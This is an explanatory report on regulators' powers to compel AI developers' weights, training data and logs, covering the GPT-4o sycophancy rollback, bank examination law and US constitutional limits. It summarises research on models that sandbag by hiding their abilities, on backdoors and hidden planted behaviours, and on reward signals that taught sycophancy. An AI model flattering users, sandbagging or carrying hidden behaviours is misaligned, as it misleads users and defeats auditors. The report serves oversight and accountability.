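# Regulators' legal powers to compel model weights, training data and logs from AI developers

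## The evidence that ties a failure to training, and the ways a government can demand it

When an AI model does harm, the company that built it holds most of the evidence about the cause. Governments have several legal powers to obtain that evidence. Some, such as bank examination and the subpoena, are much older than AI. Legislators wrote others with AI in mind, including the enforcement powers in the European Union's AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2026. How much these powers can achieve depends on what evidence exists, which depends on how developers make a model.

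A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it behaves. Training sets these weights, starting with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes it on example answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Before release, the developer also builds software around the model, including a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions in every conversation.

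*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists poisoned training data, a hidden backdoor, malicious text that reaches the model during use, a corrupted document store and a swapped model among the possible causes of harm. It also includes the possibility that nobody attacked anything and a model working as built produced a harmful output. Attributing a failure to training means showing that it came from what the model learned in training and not from the model's instructions, surrounding software or user.

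### What the evidence consists of

| Item | What it is | What an examiner can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The numbers in the finished model | Whether this exact model misbehaves under controlled conditions, and what happens inside it when it does |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the weights from moments during training | When in training the behaviour appeared |
| Pretraining data | The text, images and other material of the first stage | Whether the model met the harmful or planted material there |
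| Human-feedback data | Ratings and comparisons of answers, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Whether people rewarded the behaviour, perhaps without meaning to |
| Reinforcement-learning environments and reward records | The software tasks and scoring rules, and the score each attempt received | Whether training paid the model for the behaviour |
| Training logs | Records of settings, measurements and changes between versions | What differed between a version that behaved and one that did not |
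| Deployment logs | Records of inputs, outputs and actions in use | What the model did, and in response to what |
| System prompts | The developer's standing instructions | Whether an instruction explains the behaviour |

Deployment logs and system prompts serve mainly to rule out other explanations, and they are the easiest items to work with. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) examined which traces of an AI system forensic investigators can already use. They found that established techniques are enough to reconstruct what a system did, or to date the first abnormal behaviour from test results and version histories, but that investigators still need new techniques to work out how a body of data or a training setting affected the finished model. They also warn that behaviour alone rarely reveals whether a developer introduced a trait deliberately or it emerged by accident,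 which is a problem for any law that depends on intent.

The full text a model received as input during an incident is usually lost once the request ends, unless somebody logged it. Weights and training data last much longer, but the developer holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the people first affected by an incident often cannot get the evidence that would best explain it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

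On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

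OpenAI's brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and added that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse. It is therefore fair to say that OpenAI traced the failure to its training rewards, though this is slightly firmer than what the company wrote.

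To confirm OpenAI's account, an outsider would have needed the weights of both the withdrawn version and its predecessor, to run them under the same system prompt and see whether the model itself had changed for the worse. They would also have needed reward records showing how much each signal counted before and after the update, and how the new signal scored flattering and plain answers to the same question. The intermediate models might have been the most revealing evidence. OpenAI says that it often tests many small training adjustments independently before combining them. If it kept those candidates, an examiner could have directly checked the central claim that each change looked harmless alone but the combination did not.

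Whether the company should have caught the problem is a separate question that requires different documents. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, but some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

Testing the released model would have shown that it flattered users but revealed very little about why. The public had the update for less than a week, and the system prompt changed between the Saturday and the Monday. Ordinary users could not remove that prompt to test the model without it. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to a change in the system prompt that may have been responsible, a reasonable guess that was hard to rule out from outside. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which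 had full access.

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause. Usage records showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The system prompt for that personality included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the pattern. OpenAI then compared responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin above answers to the same problem that didn't. Over the course of training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, which showed that the habit had spread beyond that personality. OpenAI also searched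 the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many more mentions. An outsider could have counted the goblins in the models' responses, but every later step drew on the company's internal records.

### What each level of access lets an examiner find

Researchers classify outside examiners by how much access they have. An examiner with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme, grey-box access covers the logs, prompts and other traces of a deployment, but not the model's internals. They name an external regulator as the typical black-box investigator.

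Definitions of "white-box access" vary. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include training data, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves it out. A statute that granted "white-box access" but did not define it could leave a regulator without the training data.

Much of the early debate was about whether black-box access is enough for an audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it is not, because auditors with the weights can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model and fine-tune it, and auditors with development documents can design better-targeted tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defended black-box access as the minimum for any audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and is easy to repeat. The two positions are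 compatible, and later experiments have made it clearer which audit tasks need which kind of access.

Black-box methods are better at discovering that a model misbehaves than the 2024 critique might suggest. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models and had an AI investigator look for it. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat. The best tool, in which a second model generated many varied openings for the target to complete, raised that to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped modestly on the easiest group of models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%, and hardly at all on models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations. This is evidence against assuming that access to weights automatically makes an audit better. But the investigator was Claude Haiku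 4.5, a 2025 model, and a stronger one might get more out of the internal tools. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also found black-box testing unreliable for spotting models that hide their abilities. Permission to train the models helped, but the auditors still misjudged most of them.

Inside access gives a much larger advantage in tracing where a behaviour came from than in finding out what a model would do, which is what AuditBench tested. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. An AI investigator with those differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better on specific details. It needed the earlier version of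 the model but not the training data. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, so the method may work less well on commercial training, which is seldom so narrow.

An examiner who also has the training data can investigate which examples caused the failure. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on thousands of pieces of bad advice, which made them misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They estimated how much each example contributed and checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining. For a model that had learned from bad career advice, about 45% of answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth cut it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost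 55%. *Concept Influence* (2026) also ranked examples and retrained models to check the rankings, this time for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy.

In the bad-advice experiment, removing the examples that a separate safety classifier rated most harmful did not significantly change the result, so reading through a dataset for harmful material is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. The most influential examples also differed from one model to another. An examiner would therefore want the data, the weights of the model in question and the means to retrain it. Retraining took little compute in this experiment because the models were small, but repeating a frontier model's training a dozen times to settle a dispute with a regulator is not realistic. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating these techniques as indicators and not as automatic proof of cause.

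Inspecting the training data would sometimes reveal nothing. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers prompt one model to favor cats and have it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes shows the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns as invisible to human inspection, although comparing the model before and after training can reveal the trait. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on to the weights. That work focused on openly available models because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service.

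All of this assumes that the examiner has received true and complete records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits by how much each relies on the company's word. At the first of their four levels, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors take most company statements at face value and cannot detect undisclosed training runs. Second-level auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and can catch cherry-picked test results, but would still miss long-running concealment. They would expect auditors to find most concealment only at the third level, where every company activity is open to examination by default, and they think that level is very difficult to reach today. Developers grant non-public access through individual contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting audits.

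### The ladder of legal powers

The least forceful way for a government to get evidence is through voluntary access, which is similar to those contracts. The company can set the terms and can end the access. The British and American AI institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release under a collaborative arrangement of this kind.

A developer under a duty to report must tell an authority about certain events without being asked. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for instance, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The developer still writes the report, so if such a duty had covered the GPT-4o update, the result might have looked much like the post-mortem of 2 May.

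In an information request, the regulator chooses the questions. Article 91 of the EU AI Act is the main example for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The weakness of these requests is that officials must know what to ask for. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a request for its sycophancy test results would have produced nothing, but one for the relative weight of each reward signal would have addressed the central issue.

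Compulsory process is a legal demand, such as a subpoena, that an authority can enforce by punishing a refusal or going to court. American agencies also use civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas and require documents, answers or testimony before any lawsuit is filed. The line between compulsory process and information requests is not always clear, because a legislature can attach penalties to information requests too.

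Inspection lets officials examine a company's premises or systems themselves. This is particularly useful because they may find things they did not know existed, such as a tester's note that a model felt slightly off.

An evaluation power gives a regulator the right to test a model and to obtain the technical access the test needs. The depth of that access limits what the regulator can learn. An official could have reproduced GPT-4o's flattery through a chat interface, but would have needed the weights of both that version and the previous one to compare their internals.

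Finally, a preservation duty obliges a company not to delete or overwrite evidence. It doesn't give the authority access to that evidence, but the other powers are of little use without it. The duty has to apply before the evidence disappears, which can happen within weeks. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default.

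These powers are better judged by what they cover, who holds them, the penalty for refusal and whether they have been used than by their names. A power over "documents" may or may not extend to a file of weights or a working reinforcement-learning environment. A consumer-protection agency and a bank supervisor can both issue demands, but only within their own remits. A large developer might choose to pay a modest fine rather than hand over its weights. Until an authority has used a power, no court has had occasion to rule on how far it extends, and the authority has not had to show that its staff could make sense of a checkpoint.

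## Bank examiners and model risk: compelled access before modern AI

American bank examiners can demand almost anything a bank holds about its models, even when they do not suspect wrongdoing. Banks used statistical models to approve loans and estimate losses long before ChatGPT, so supervisors have had decades to work out how an outsider should check a model. This makes bank supervision the strongest long-standing precedent for government access to a private company's models.

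### The power to examine

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. Under section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code, its examiners must examine every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank". They may also question the bank's officers and agents under oath, according to *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, the Federal Reserve's copy of the provision.

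That wording doesn't mention models, but a model that decides who gets a loan is plainly among a bank's affairs. Examiners also don't need a complaint or an incident to start an examination. This helps with attribution, because an examiner who visited last year may already have documents on the version of a model that came before the faulty one.

If a bank refuses to hand over documents, section 1818 of the same title lets the banking agencies issue cease-and-desist orders, impose fines and remove officers. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. Banks also need their regulators' approval for mergers, which gives them another reason to comply.

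Bank examinations are largely confidential. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examiners' reports, and a bank generally may not publish the reports about it. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed in June 2026 to loosen these rules slightly by allowing some disclosures without its prior authorization. Confidentiality makes it easier for a bank to hand over proprietary material. It would reassure an AI developer less, because a frontier model's weights are worth far more to a thief than a bank's lending formula.

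### What supervisors ask about models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance (SR 11-7 and OCC Bulletin 2011-12) on "model risk", the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document them, have people independent of the developers validate them, and subject them to "effective challenge". The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017.

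The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on any such theory.

Effective challenge means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. The expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update evidently lacked that standing.

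Validation has three parts. Reviewers assess the model's design, including its assumptions and choice of data. They compare its outputs with what later happened. They keep monitoring it in case customers or markets change. The 2026 text gives banks latitude over who does this work. The agencies wrote that quality depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the bank's organisation chart. They describe a model inventory only as common industry practice.

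The new guidance is weak in other ways too. The agencies aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that ignoring it will not by itself bring supervisory criticism, although they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The best-known official framework for checking models also no longer covers the models that now cause most concern. It excludes generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies say both are new and changing quickly.

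Bankers had wanted the guidance changed, and Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, complained that supervisors often judged banks' AI under guidance older than generative AI, which he said created uncertainty and held back innovation (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). But the revision did not narrow section 481, so examiners can still ask about a bank's chatbot. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that general expectations about risk management also still apply to it.

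In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that renamed AI. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the records a bank may keep under it, including a system's origin, the data it can reach, and its prompts, outputs and logs. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

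Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that three top US regulators were questioning banks about Chinese-developed technology and the banks' control over increasingly autonomous systems. Earlier in the year, supervisors wanted to know who had authority to shut a system down and whether the bank had an exit plan if a supplier suffered a safety breach, according to The Daily Record (2026). These questions concern how a bank uses AI, and the answers would reveal little about how a developer trained it.

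### Examining a credit-scoring model

Credit scoring models, which predate modern AI, show what full access allows. Suppose a bank has built its own to score applications for personal loans. The model multiplies facts about each applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, by numbers called coefficients, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of default. The coefficients correspond to a language model's weights, though there may be only twenty of them. The bank chose them by fitting the model to the records of past borrowers.

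The examiner begins with the model inventory to see which version of the model is in use and how much lending depends on it. Next, the examiner reads the development papers to learn what the model is for, which borrowers' records were used to build it, which variables the builders rejected, and how it performed on borrowers held back for testing. The examiner then reads the validators' report and checks whether anyone acted on their objections. Finally, the examiner compares predicted defaults with actual ones.

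Suppose a bank's model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 400 did. The examiner can ask for the figures by year, region and type of application. If almost all the extra defaults came from people who applied through a new mobile app, and the development data contained nobody like them, the most likely cause is the training data. The bank can refit the model on an ordinary computer with app customers included and see whether the gap closes. A recession would probably have raised defaults among customers of every kind. If loan officers had been overruling the model, the decision records would show it.

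| What the examiner can see | Nearest equivalent for a large language model |
|---|---|
| Coefficients and code | Final weights and the software that runs them |
| Earlier versions of the model | Checkpoints and previous releases |
| Records of past borrowers | Training data |
| Development papers and tests | Training logs and pre-release test results |
| Validators' reports and managers' replies | Internal safety reviews |
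| Scores, loan decisions and staff overrides | Deployment logs |
| Comparisons of predicted and actual defaults | Tests and monitoring after release |

Even here the evidence is incomplete, because the bank has no direct data on whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

There is no well-known public case of an examiner tracing a bank model's failure to its training data, though one may have done so in a confidential report. Such tracing is unlikely to be routine, because the guidance leaves the bank to diagnose and repair a faulty model, and the examiner mostly judges whether the bank did so properly. The OCC issued specific guidance for examining credit-scoring models in 1997, but its *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded it along with the 2011 guidance and the relevant booklet of the OCC examiners' handbook.

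### Reaching the companies that supply banks

Access is harder when a bank uses a vendor's model. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that a vendor may treat its code, data or methods as proprietary and withhold them from the bank. An examiner then cannot get them from the bank either.

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 gives regulators a way to reach a bank's suppliers directly. In the late 1950s small banks were forming joint ventures to process checks, and regulators wanted to keep overseeing the work. Richards, who once managed the Federal Reserve's programme for supervising banks' technology, explains in *Time to Admit the Limits of the Bank Service Company Act* that the original law had banks secure the regulators' access by contract, and that Congress strengthened the regulators' direct authority over suppliers in 1978.

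When a bank has another company perform certain services for it, section 1867(c) lets regulators examine that performance "to the same extent as if" the bank were doing the work on its own premises (text on govinfo). The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes that regulators use this power on significant suppliers.

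Whether the Bank Service Company Act could reach an AI developer depends partly on what the developer does for the bank. *The Limits of the Bank Service Company Act* (Cunningham, 2024) describes the Act as covering "enumerated services", which include clerical, bookkeeping, accounting and statistical work. Anthropic now offers banks AI agents that support underwriting and help check customers' identities, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Races OpenAI to Capture the Banking’s Services Core*. Those tasks look a lot like clerical and statistical work. It is less clear whether the Act covers a general chatbot that bank staff use to polish their emails.

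Officials already treat AI companies as suppliers of this sort. The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) lists AI among the essential services that outside companies provide. The credit union regulator currently cannot examine technology suppliers. GAO, Congress's audit office, has urged Congress to consider giving it that power, partly because of the risks from AI providers.

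The permitted depth of an examination is less certain. A regulator would argue that examiners could see the weights and training data if the bank had built the model itself, so they should be able to see them at the supplier. The developer would answer that the Act covers only the performance of services for a bank, and that it trained its model for general use before the bank became a customer. Both readings are defensible, but the regulator's case seems strong for logs of the bank's own use and tests of the version it uses, reasonable for the weights, and weakest for pretraining data.

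The regulator's power over a developer also depends on how the bank obtains its AI. If the bank uses the model through a cloud company, the developer is one step further removed, and the regulator would have to argue that the bank still "causes" the developer's work. If the bank downloads an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and runs it on its own computers, nobody is performing a service. An examiner could then inspect the weights at the bank, but would have no claim under the Act to a foreign developer's training data.

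Enforcement against outside contractors is another weak point. The Act expressly applies section 1818 to companies that banks own for this purpose, but its clause on outside contractors provides only that their work is subject to "regulation and examination". Richards doubts whether regulators could fine such a contractor or order it to stop a practice. They can put pressure on the bank instead, which may have to find another supplier.

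Richards knows of suppliers that objected to an examination, but of none that formally challenged the regulators' authority. The few public enforcement actions were written agreements, including one with First Data in 1999 over the Year 2000 computer problem and another with the software company Jack Henry in 2013 over disaster recovery. The main programme covered between 12 and 20 of the largest technology suppliers, whose names the agencies have never published. A 2023 audit found that the FDIC took up to six months to send some reports to the banks concerned, by which time the reports were often useless. There is no public evidence that an agency has used the Act to examine an AI developer.

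That could change. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said regulators were considering how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos model as part of their oversight of banks' suppliers (Roland, 2026, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic’s Mythos AI, Bowman says*). CBA (2026), an industry association, encouraged regulators to use the Act to deal with suppliers directly. In September regulators proposed closer oversight of "core" providers, the companies that run smaller banks' basic systems. They said these firms sometimes gave banks little transparency (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Banks have much the same complaint about AI suppliers, which the proposal does not target.

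### Could AI developers be supervised like banks?

One objection to using bank examination as a precedent for AI is that banks accept it in return for a charter and federal deposit insurance, both of which they can lose. An AI developer needs no licence to train a model in the United States, so a regulator has nothing comparable to withdraw.

Those who favour bank-style supervision of AI can reply that Congress chose this bargain and could choose another, within the constitutional limits on inspection. Deposit insurance justifies examination partly because the public pays when a bank fails. The public would also bear much of the cost of a serious AI accident, without having agreed to insure anybody. The Bank Service Company Act is a useful precedent because it can cover suppliers that have neither a charter nor insured deposits. But those suppliers chose to work for banks, and their examination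 is tied to that work, so a law covering every frontier developer would be a much bigger step.

I find the practical difficulties more serious than the missing charter.

A loan model predicts an event that either happens or doesn't, so an examiner can count its errors. Nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a chatbot flatters people too much. Bank examiners also rely on the bank's own testing and documentation of its model. If an AI developer had not tested and documented its model, an examiner would have little to review.

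Technical expertise is a problem even for bank regulators. Richards estimates that around 600 of some 10,000 federal bank examiners specialise in technology. She recalls examiners with dated skills visiting global technology companies every few years to tell them how often to change their passwords, a description she calls only a slight exaggeration. She thinks the agencies are badly placed to assess such companies and would keep the Act for narrow purposes, such as the 2021 rule that makes suppliers report cybersecurity incidents. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more confident in examiners' existing tools, but he is writing about banks' use of AI, which is easier to examine than the laboratory that made it.

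Proposals to station resident evaluators inside AI companies resemble the practice of keeping examiners permanently at the largest banks. Those examiners were ineffective before the 2008 financial crisis even though they worked inside the banks. Conti-Brown and Vanatta write in *Banker's Thumb* that the examiners have since had a reputation for helping banks expand and take risks. Examiners must also be free to act on what they find. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators in October 2026 to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise a bank formally, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

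## Constitutional limits on compelled disclosure in the United States

A national bank accepts examination as a condition of its charter, but an American AI developer has not agreed to anything similar. If a government demands its weights or records, the developer can object that the demand is an unreasonable search, forces the company to incriminate itself, takes property without payment, or compels speech. Under existing precedent, none of these objections protects weights from a carefully written subpoena. They are much stronger against requirements to publish, surprise inspections, and laws that make a company give opinions about its own product.

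No court appears to have decided whether a regulator can compel a developer to hand over a frontier model's weights. The most relevant precedents come from other industries and concern salt producers, junkyards, pesticides and hotel registers.

### Subpoenas, inspections and warrants

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search an office for evidence of a crime, and a judge issues one only on probable cause, but an agency that sends a subpoena faces a much lower standard. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal official who enforced the minimum wage could demand a newspaper company's records without probable cause or a specific charge, because nobody was going to enter the building and search it. *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) concerned an order that salt producers report on how they were obeying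 an earlier ruling. The Court said an agency could act on nothing more than "official curiosity" if it has authority over the subject, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

A demand for model weights can easily meet this standard, because an investigator can identify one version of a model in a single line and its weights would fit on a handful of hard drives. A demand for every checkpoint, all the training data or a year of logs is easier to attack as indefinite or burdensome. Even then, a challenge is hard to win. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court in Washington expected companies to show that compliance would seriously hinder their normal business.

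Logs raise a separate problem because they contain other people's conversations. Christopher Slobogin's *Subpoenas and Privacy* (2005) argues that courts relaxed the rules on subpoenas so that officials could police businesses, and that they should not apply those relaxed rules to personal records that a business holds. The Supreme Court moved some way towards that view in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it required a warrant for a phone company's records of a customer's movements. Courts have not settled whether the same reasoning covers what people tell a chatbot.

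Officials who want to enter a developer's offices face stricter rules. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) required workplace-safety inspectors to get a warrant if the owner turned them away, although a neutral inspection plan could justify the warrant without suspicion of that firm. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court let police inspect a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant because the trade was "closely regulated". Even in such a trade, warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve a substantial government interest, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion.

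*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests that the exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. Los Angeles had made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because hotels had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. It also noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Frontier AI does not appear to qualify as a fifth, since it needs no licence and has had its own state safety laws for only about a year. A legislature that wants on-site inspections can avoid the problem by requiring a warrant, or a hearing before any penalty.

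Criminal investigators have stronger tools. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), if a company objects that a grand jury subpoena is irrelevant, the judge must enforce it unless there is no reasonable possibility that the material will yield information relevant to the investigation. With a search warrant, agents can copy the weights themselves instead of relying on the company to select the right files. But they must first show probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and many AI failures, such as a chatbot flattering its users, are not crimes. Grand jury secrecy also limits who can use the evidence. Since *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), even government lawyers preparing a civil case have needed a court order to see it.

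### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to be witnesses against themselves in criminal cases, but corporations cannot claim this protection. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court reasoned that the state creates corporations and keeps the right to find out whether they have abused their powers. The Court also called the subpoena in that case far too sweeping, so corporations still have some protection under the Fourth Amendment.

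In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court required the president of two small companies to hand over their records, even though he argued that doing so would incriminate him personally. The Court did bar prosecutors from telling a jury that he had produced them. An AI developer's chief scientist therefore could not withhold a model checkpoint on the ground that producing it would reveal incriminating knowledge.

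Employees can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because investigators can seldom tell from a reward function alone why somebody chose it. Prosecutors can obtain the answers by granting immunity, which most regulators cannot do on their own.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A trade secret, information valuable because competitors do not have it, can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's power to use and disclose its test data. Between 1972 and 1978, the government had promised by law to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets, and the Supreme Court ruled that breaking this promise could be a taking. It found no taking of data that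 Monsanto submitted after Congress changed the terms in 1978, because the company knew the new terms when it submitted the data. For any taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not get an order blocking the use or disclosure.

Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts assess a rule that falls short of outright seizure by weighing the owner's economic loss, the character of the government's action and whether the owner had reasonable, investment-backed expectations. A federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law on such grounds in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), although the judges in the majority did not agree on their reasons. The law required tobacco companies to list each brand's additives in order of weight, and allowed officials to publish the lists if that might improve public health.

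The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California and therefore most of the leading AI developers, has since been less protective of trade secrets. *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report on price increases. The state publishes the information but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. According to the court's opinion, reproduced in PhRMA's *Appendix* (2026), manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by the end of 2023, and the state had never disclosed one. The court refused to rule that every use of the public-interest exception would be a taking. Judge Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed on this point because Oregon law had long contained such an exception.

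PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, complains that under this reasoning a drug maker can never bring a takings claim. In June the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on whether to hear the case, according to Moreno (2026), *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

If a regulator published a frontier model's weights, it would destroy most of their commercial value, and the developer would have a strong claim for compensation. The developer can keep selling access to the model if the regulator examines the weights in confidence. The same is largely true of source code and reward functions. With training data, the secret may lie less in the texts, many of which are available online, than in how the developer chose and filtered them.

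Scholars disagree about how much secrecy a company may expect. Richard Epstein argued in *The Constitutional Protection of Trade Secrets under the Takings Clause* (2004) for treating trade secrets much like other private property, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) makes a similar case against mandatory disclosure. Hattingh replies in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) that states have always balanced secrecy against the public's interest in information, and that AI companies invested in a new field where they should have foreseen regulation. He concedes that giving information to regulators alone might meet some of the public's need. His point about expectations also suggests that a legislature should act early, because requiring disclosure after ten years of promising AI developers secrecy would be expensive for the state.

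### Are code and weights speech?

The First Amendment protects some computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger each challenged export controls that restricted their publication of encryption software. A Ninth Circuit panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it allowed courts to consider what the code does when it runs.

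Model weights are harder to defend as protected speech than source code, because programmers do not read them to learn each other's ideas. Alan Rozenshtein argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that weights are not expressive in the way source code is. Jane Bambauer's *Is Data Speech?* (2014), which predates large language models, offers developers a better argument, that the First Amendment should protect the making of data because data is a means of producing knowledge.

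A regulator may not need to win this debate. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish and the government stopped them, whereas a developer who receives a subpoena wants to withhold material that already exists. People have had to hand over existing letters and diaries for centuries. The free-speech problem is much more serious when a law requires a company to write something new.

### Laws that make companies describe themselves

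*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to laws compelling speech. Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. For commercial speech, courts may use intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement. It allows the government to require purely factual, uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

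*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient test harder to use. The Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices about abortion that California required in pregnancy centres, because the subject was controversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court objected to making the company explain itself in terms the state had chosen, but suggested that the state could still make it disclose its existing policies.

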